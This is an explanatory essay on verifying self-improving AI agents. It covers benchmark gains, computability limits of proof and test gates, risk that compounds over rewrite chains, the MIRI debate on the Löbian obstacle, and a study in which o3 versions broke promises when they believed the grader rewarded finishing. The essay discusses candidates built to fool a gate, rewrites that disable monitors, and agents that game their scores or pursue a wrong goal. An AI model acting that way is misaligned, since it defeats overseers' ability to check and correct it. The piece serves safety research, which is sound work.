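| Huxley, GPT-5-mini (Wang and colleagues) | SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks: 53.2% → 61.4% | SWE-bench Lite, 207 unseen tasks: 34.8% → 40.1% |
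| Huxley, Qwen3.6 (Liu and colleagues) | Polyglot, 60 tasks: 50.8% → 77.9% | SWE-bench Pro: 16.7% → 13.3%; SWE-bench Multilingual: 41.7% → 43.3% |
| Mendel, Qwen3.6 (Liu and colleagues) | Polyglot, 60 tasks: 50.8% → 93.2% | SWE-bench Pro: 16.7% → 26.7%; SWE-bench Multilingual: 41.7% → 55.0% |

The 225 tasks in the first row include the 50 used for selection. If the agents did equally well on those 50 both times, the gain on the other 175 was about 14 points, or 60% of the 24 points gained in the search. In the second row, 5.3 of the 8.2 points remained, or about 65%. So slightly less than two thirds of the gain remained on similar tasks.

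Much less of the gain remained on different kinds of task. The Mendel version kept between a quarter and a third of its gain, and the Huxley version kept almost none. Luck in selection explains only part of this loss. A rewrite may really help with short exercises in a single file but be useless in a large codebase. The Darwin Gödel Machine's results fit this explanation. The agent it evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the original agent, but the agent it evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the original.

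Darzi and colleagues offer the cleanest measurement, because they used separate tasks for fitting the formula, choosing the agent and reporting the final score, and repeated each search twelve times. Choosing whichever of the first 96 rewrites scored best on 16 tasks raised the score on unseen tasks by 1.6 to 3.2 points. The Huxley-style searches raised it by 3.7 to 6.6 points, and those with the formula by 4.3 to 7.8. For comparison, replacing GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the original agent, without rewriting it, raised its Polyglot score by 35 points.

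## What proofs and tests can guarantee over many changes

A test gate can accept a rewrite that passed by luck, and a proof gate can reject a good rewrite because nobody has found a proof. According to *The Self-Improvement Problem* (October 2026), no automatic gate can avoid both kinds of error for every possible program.

### A candidate that reacts to the gate

Suppose a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise scores 0. The present program p outputs 0, so a rewrite is an improvement exactly when it scores 1. Let V be any gate that always reaches a verdict. By Kleene's recursion theorem, which gives a program access to its own code, there is a candidate q that works like this:

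1. It runs V on the proposal to replace p with q.
2. If V accepts, q outputs 0.
3. If V rejects, q outputs 1.

If V accepts q, then q is no better than p, and if V rejects q, then q is an improvement on p. The same construction works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, as long as at least two programs score differently.

A gate that uses random coin flips does no better. Suppose it gives the wrong verdict with a probability of at most 1/3. Since it always stops, an ordinary program can try every possible sequence of flips, calculate the exact probability of acceptance and accept if this is at least 1/2. This program would be a perfect gate without coins, which cannot exist. Keeping the gate's code secret makes q harder to write, but q still exists, and a proposer can learn to predict a secret gate from its verdicts. Asking the gate to find only one improvement in a list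 of proposals doesn't help either, because the program that generates the list can include a candidate like q.

Limiting the running time and the number of proposals restores the guarantee. If the gate runs each of a fixed number of proposals for at most T steps, it can try them all and will find an improvement whenever the list contains one. An improvement here means a higher score within T steps. The trick with q fails because q would have to run the whole gate within T steps, and the gate takes longer than that.

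A program's score within T steps can rise while its true score falls. Suppose a program can solve ten tasks, but each takes more than T steps, so its measured score is 0. Each rewrite makes one task fast enough to count and leaves the program unable to solve another. After five rewrites, the measured score has risen by one each time, from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. This happens even though no program in the chain reacts to the gate. The paper proposes repeating the evaluation from time to time with a larger time limit.

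### Impossible for all programs, possible for some

A proof gate with a sound theory never accepts a change that isn't an improvement, so it must miss some improvements. *The Self-Improvement Problem* shows that it misses infinitely many. With the score above, this happens only because the gate may have to prove that the *old* program never outputs 1, and no sound theory proves every true statement of that kind.

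If the old program clearly scores 0, as p does, a record of the new program's run can prove any improvement, even for candidates like q. Such a candidate can react to the gate's verdict on one particular proof. But if the gate rejects that proof and the candidate outputs 1, the suggester can submit a record of the run as a second proof. The impossibility theorem applies to gates that must give a single final verdict on each program.

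*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, June 2026) draws a much stronger conclusion, that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. The paper considers a fixed procedure that turns any program into its successor. It proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the procedure leaves the program's safety status unchanged.

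The theorem does not imply this, because it covers programs whose present safety is unknown, whereas a gate starts from a program it has already approved. In the paper's example, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and Φ keeps only the answer to input 0. No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether Φ changes its safety. But if we know that a program answers every input, we also know that Φ will make it unsafe.

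Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the theorem does not apply if Φ can make only rewrites from a suitable fixed set, though Φ then loses some capacity for improvement. The delivery van's program, for instance, could keep adding new route planners while its steering commands still passed through a fixed check. One proof about the check would cover every version of the program, even though its behaviour would keep changing.

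Another theorem in the paper shows that if a gate tests a program's outputs on only finitely many inputs, it can accept a program that is right on those inputs and wrong on all others, and that this can happen again after every rewrite. A proof avoids this because it is about the code, which is how the induction for merge sort covered lists of every length.

Even tests can give certainty if the class of programs is narrow enough. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, May 2026) studies an agent that learns a rule from a teacher and has to decide when it can do without the teacher. To adapt Lu's example, suppose the van's program has to learn which parcels need a signature. A parcel may be fragile, heavy or urgent, and some of these properties are on a list. The program knows that a parcel needs a signature if it has an odd number of the listed properties, but it doesn't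 know which properties are listed.

Suppose the program asks about a fragile and heavy parcel, a fragile and urgent one, and a heavy and urgent one, and the answers are no, yes and yes. The list could be "fragile, heavy" or just "urgent". The third question added no information, because its answer follows from the first two. If the program had instead asked about a parcel that was only fragile, it would have known the rule for every parcel.

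This certainty comes from knowing the form of the rule. Lu proves that no algorithm can find, for any two programs that always answer yes or no, a finite set of inputs guaranteed to reveal any difference between them. Simulations show that exact knowledge is hard to get from random inputs when informative ones are rare. In one setting, an agent that stopped when tests indicated an error rate of at most 2% could dismiss its teacher in 91% of tasks, with an average error of about 0.3%. Within the same limit on learning, an agent that waited for random inputs to settle the rule completely could dismiss its teacher in only 5% of tasks. When that agent could instead choose its questions using the known form of the rule, it always succeeded.

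An impossibility result about all programs therefore doesn't rule out a gate that accepts only a restricted class. The gate's value depends on how many useful rewrites fall outside that class, which computability theory can't determine.

### How errors add up

A gate that is right almost every time may still fail over a long chain of rewrites. Fallenstein uses this to argue for proofs in MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), an interview with Muehlhauser. Suppose an agent makes N rewrites, and each has an independent probability p of causing a catastrophe. The probability that none does is

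(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN).

For a billion rewrites and a total risk of 1%, p can be at most about 0.01/10⁹ = 10⁻¹¹, or one in 100 billion.

Tests can hardly establish such a low failure rate. If the true rate is p, the probability that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. So n trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3/n. For a rate of 10⁻¹¹, this takes 3 × 10¹¹ trials. Each trial is a complete rewrite whose consequences somebody observes, so the agent would need 300 trial rewrites for every real one.

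The ratio is the same for short chains, but the total cost is manageable. The Darwin Gödel Machine's run on SWE-bench cost about $275 per round. At that price, enough trials for a chain of 100 rewrites would cost about $8 million, while enough for a billion rewrites would cost about $80 trillion.

A stricter gate accepts fewer unsafe rewrites, but it also rejects more safe ones. Scrivens (2026) calculates the size of this tradeoff in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*. Suppose a gate measures some feature of each rewrite, and the measurements for safe and unsafe rewrites form two overlapping bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. If the gate accepts only one in a million unsafe rewrites, it can accept at most about 87 in a million safe ones. By comparison, a verifier that can prove half of the safe rewrites safe accepts 500,000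 in a million.

This gap depends heavily on the distance between the curves. By the same formula, the gate accepts about 40,000 of every million safe rewrites if the centres are three standard deviations apart, and about 600,000 if they are five apart. Combining 25 independent measurements would increase the distance from one standard deviation to five. Better or more numerous tests can therefore close the gap, provided their errors are independent.

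For endless chains, Scrivens also proves that if such a gate's error rates fall like a power of n, fast enough for their total to be finite, the expected number of improvements it accepts is also finite. The proof does not cover some rates that fall more slowly. A companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), reports that classifiers failed to meet both requirements in all 18 configurations it tried. But the requirements concern infinite sums, which no experiment can measure, so these results only describe how the classifiers performed over limited runs.

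Scrivens proposes a verifier that accepts only small changes. Suppose a robot's path stays at least a distance m from every obstacle, and changing its program's parameters by a distance d moves the path by at most L × d. Then any change smaller than m/L is safe. On the language model GPT-2, a verifier of this type accepted 35% of the safe changes, but L was an estimate, so the result was not fully proved.

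### What the arithmetic takes for granted

Fallenstein calls a risk of one in 100 billion per rewrite "sufficient" but "not really necessary". It is sufficient whether or not the failures are independent, because the total risk over N rewrites is never more than N × p, where p is the risk per rewrite. But if failures tend to happen together, the agent can tolerate much more risk per rewrite. For example, if every rewrite depends on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 1% chance of being wrong, the risk is 1% for each rewrite and still 1% for the whole chain.

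The risk can also vary from step to step. If it is 0.5% for the first rewrite and halves with each one after that, the total stays below 1% however long the chain gets. But the gate then has to keep improving, and by the 30th rewrite the permitted risk is below 10⁻¹¹.

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, suggested a more flexible approach, which Muehlhauser put to Fallenstein in the interview. It uses a *martingale*, a random quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. A safety bound only requires that the expected next value never be higher than the present one. Suppose a number that is never negative measures how far an agent has drifted from its goal. It starts at 0.01, and the goal is lost if it reaches 1. Each rewrite may raise or lower the number, but doesn't raise it on average. The probability of ever reaching 1 is then at most 1%, even over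 infinitely many rewrites. If we freeze the number once it reaches 1, its average is still at most 0.01. Because the number is never negative, that average would be impossible if it reached 1 more than 1% of the time.

Fallenstein replied that this permits slightly larger risks in some circumstances, but that most rewrites would still need extremely high confidence. The example partly supports this. If every rewrite raised the number by 10⁻⁹ on average, a billion rewrites would add 1, and the bound would be worthless. Ruling this out would require knowing the average effect of a rewrite more precisely than tests could measure it, unless the agent repaired drift strongly enough to leave a margin.

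The arithmetic counts every failure as final, but an agent can undo some failures if it keeps its earlier versions. If an outside monitor catches and reverses 999 out of 1,000 bad rewrites in time, each rewrite can be a thousand times more likely to be bad without raising the overall risk. This doesn't help with a rewrite that disables the monitor or does damage nobody recognises. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), the transcript of a 2013 discussion, Yudkowsky argues that changed goals are especially hard to notice because, unlike false beliefs, they don't lead to wrong predictions that the rest of the system can detect.

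Fallenstein also assumes the figure of a billion rewrites without deriving it. The self-improving systems built so far have made far fewer, and rewrites that provably leave a program's output unchanged add almost nothing to the risk.

Tests are less reliable, even over a short chain of changes, if later conditions differ from those in the trials. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky accepts that a thousand successful draws from a barrel are good evidence about the next draw from it, but argues that 10,000 simulations followed by one use in the real world are not draws from the same barrel. Fallenstein likewise argues that nobody can simulate how an early rewrite will turn out after the agent has become vastly more capable. Steinhardt replies that the world changes all the time, so an agent that couldn't cope with change would fail long before it became that capable.

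### A wrong goal that every proof preserves

Yudkowsky's own example of such a change is a problem for proofs as well as tests. Programmers want an AI to make people happy, and in 10,000 trials it does. Its actual goal is to produce smiles, and at first it can only do that by making people happy. Once it can manufacture smiling faces directly, it does that instead. Steinhardt called this an "extraordinarily dysfunctional AI". Yudkowsky replied that the AI understood the difference perfectly well and that the programmers had misunderstood its goal.

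A proof gate would have helped only if the programmers had written down the right goal. Suppose the van's goal is for every parcel to have a delivery scan by six o'clock. A successor could scan all the parcels at the depot, leave them there, and prove that this achieves the goal. Every later successor could prove the same thing, and the gate would preserve the wrong goal because it checks each proof correctly.

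The risk from a flawed specification does not grow with the number of rewrites, but the risk from independent test errors does. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the specification is disastrously wrong, and that the proofs are otherwise perfect. The total risk is 5% after one rewrite and still 5% after a billion, and more proofs from the same specification would not reduce it. If an agent relies on tests instead, with an independent risk of one in 10,000 per rewrite, its total risk is 1% after 100 rewrites and 63% after 10,000. That risk passes 5% after about 500 rewrites, so with these numbers tests are safer for shorter chains and proofs for longer ones.

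### Whether human reasoning is good enough

Steinhardt's more basic objection to MIRI's work on Löb's theorem was that programmers routinely prove facts about programs, even though no method works for all programs, and that an agent can choose rewrites that are easy to check. For example, it could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and propose only rewrites for which a simple procedure can determine the effect on those groups. It could also require a proof with every rewrite, even though this would exclude some good ones.

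Fallenstein answered that MIRI had started from this rule, and that the difficulty was the Löbian obstacle, not the loss of good rewrites. Checking the first few programs in detail doesn't remove the obstacle, because a much more intelligent program will design the millionth one.

Steinhardt also pointed out that people predict their own behaviour fairly well without running into Löb's theorem. Others extended this point, arguing that evolution produced humans, who can reason about themselves, without anyone first solving the Löbian obstacle, so ordinary AI development will probably produce machines that can too.

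Yudkowsky replied that humans don't make billions of changes to themselves in a row, so their example doesn't show that human reasoning is good enough for that many changes. In Open Philanthropy's transcript, he rated humans at about 2 on a scale of self-modification from 0 for a bacterium to 10 for a superintelligent machine. Steinhardt accepted that rating but stressed that the brain is robust because hardly any of its decisions depend on a single part. In the interview with Fallenstein, Muehlhauser made a point similar to Yudkowsky's. He said that his change from fundamentalist Christianity to a scientific outlook altered how he weighed evidence, but not his brain's basic learning algorithms.

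The argument from evolution shows that selection can produce minds that reason about themselves without a formal theory of how they do it, but not that selection preserves a goal. Yudkowsky's example is human appetites, which evolved in an environment without high-fructose corn syrup.

To pinpoint the disagreement, Fallenstein proposed a thought experiment in which a computer copy of Steinhardt's brain tries to make itself superintelligent through billions of small changes while keeping its values. Fallenstein expected the copy either to fail or to realise that it needed formal proofs for most of the changes. Steinhardt thought some form of more humanlike reasoning would probably be safe enough.

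Later work has settled parts of this exchange. Steinhardt was right that self-improving programs could make progress without an answer to Löb's theorem, as the Darwin Gödel Machine and similar systems have. Fallenstein was right to expect that AI would make formal verification much easier, which Muehlhauser had doubted, and AI agents have since written the proofs for an entire operating-system kernel. Fallenstein also predicted that using probabilities would not simply remove the problems of self-reference, and logical inductors partly confirm this. They come to treat their later judgements as reliable, but an agent that relies on them can still put off a task forever. Nobody has tested the central question of whether an agent without proofs can keep its goal through a very long chain of rewrites.

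### What selection by score favours

A test gate keeps programs that score well, whatever the reason. Suppose one agent aims to deliver parcels on time, and another aims to satisfy the program that grades it. As long as the grader rewards punctual delivery, both can behave identically and get the same score.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell such agents apart. The researchers studied language models trained by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if a grader gives them high marks. They trained two copies of a model further on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a task that made them choose between finishing and keeping an explicit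 promise. The more their choices differed, the more the model's behaviour depended on what it believed the grader rewarded.

The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. An earlier version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing and 24% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of 16 percentage points. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, a gap of 78 points. On coding tasks, where the beliefs concerned trivial choices such as which kind of loop to use, later versions also tended to do what they believed the grader preferred more often, though the trend varied between tasks. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, training that rewarded cheating on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

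This is indirect evidence about self-modifying agents, because the training changed the models' weights, not their code, though it repeatedly favoured whatever scored well, as variation and selection do. The main results also come from a single run. Hiding the test data, as some of the evolutionary systems do, would not remove the problem, because an agent can act on a guess about what the grader rewards. When a prompt stated the grader's preference, some models recognised the experiment as a test, which is one reason Højmark and colleagues used documents instead.

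### Dividing the work between proofs and tests

An agent can use both proofs and tests, each for the properties it suits. Fallenstein expected a safe AI to prove that the code for checking future rewrites works correctly, and to rely on experience for tasks such as image processing, where it can recover from mistakes. Even for those tasks, it might prove something modest, such as that the algorithm always finishes within a certain number of steps. Yudkowsky did not mind where a suggestion came from, as long as it came with a proof and its source could not break out of its sandbox. He was much more worried about a system that mutates its own rules for acting, tries them in simulation and keeps the best, especially if those rules also control self-modification.

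For the delivery van, a language model could propose new route planners by any method. The gate would require a proof that a rewrite does not change the check on steering commands, the gate itself, the test data or the stored copy of the previous version. Tests on delivery days not used in the search would then determine whether the new planner was better. The old version would have to keep driving until the proof and tests were complete. Otherwise, as Gumbau Mezquita points out, the new one would be acting before anyone had certified it.

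The Löbian obstacle does not arise for the steering check, because the parent never has to rely on its successor's proofs. Every command passes through the same check, whichever program issues it. Lu's learning agent has a similar structure. The part that proposes questions can rewrite itself freely, while a protected part decides which questions to ask the teacher and when the agent has learned enough.

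However, the protected part cannot improve. If the agent tries to replace its gate with a better one that will in turn approve rewrites, it faces the same obstacle again. A person could approve that change instead. The theorems in *The Self-Improvement Problem* do not apply to a gate that consults a human, but that doesn't mean the human will judge correctly.

The steering check also prevents only harms that its designers could describe precisely. A van that never makes a forbidden turn can still leave all its parcels at the depot and record them as delivered. The agent depends on its tests to catch failures like this, so errors can still accumulate and selection can still favour programs that score well without doing the job. If the designers have protected the right parts, a person who notices such a failure can restore the previous version.
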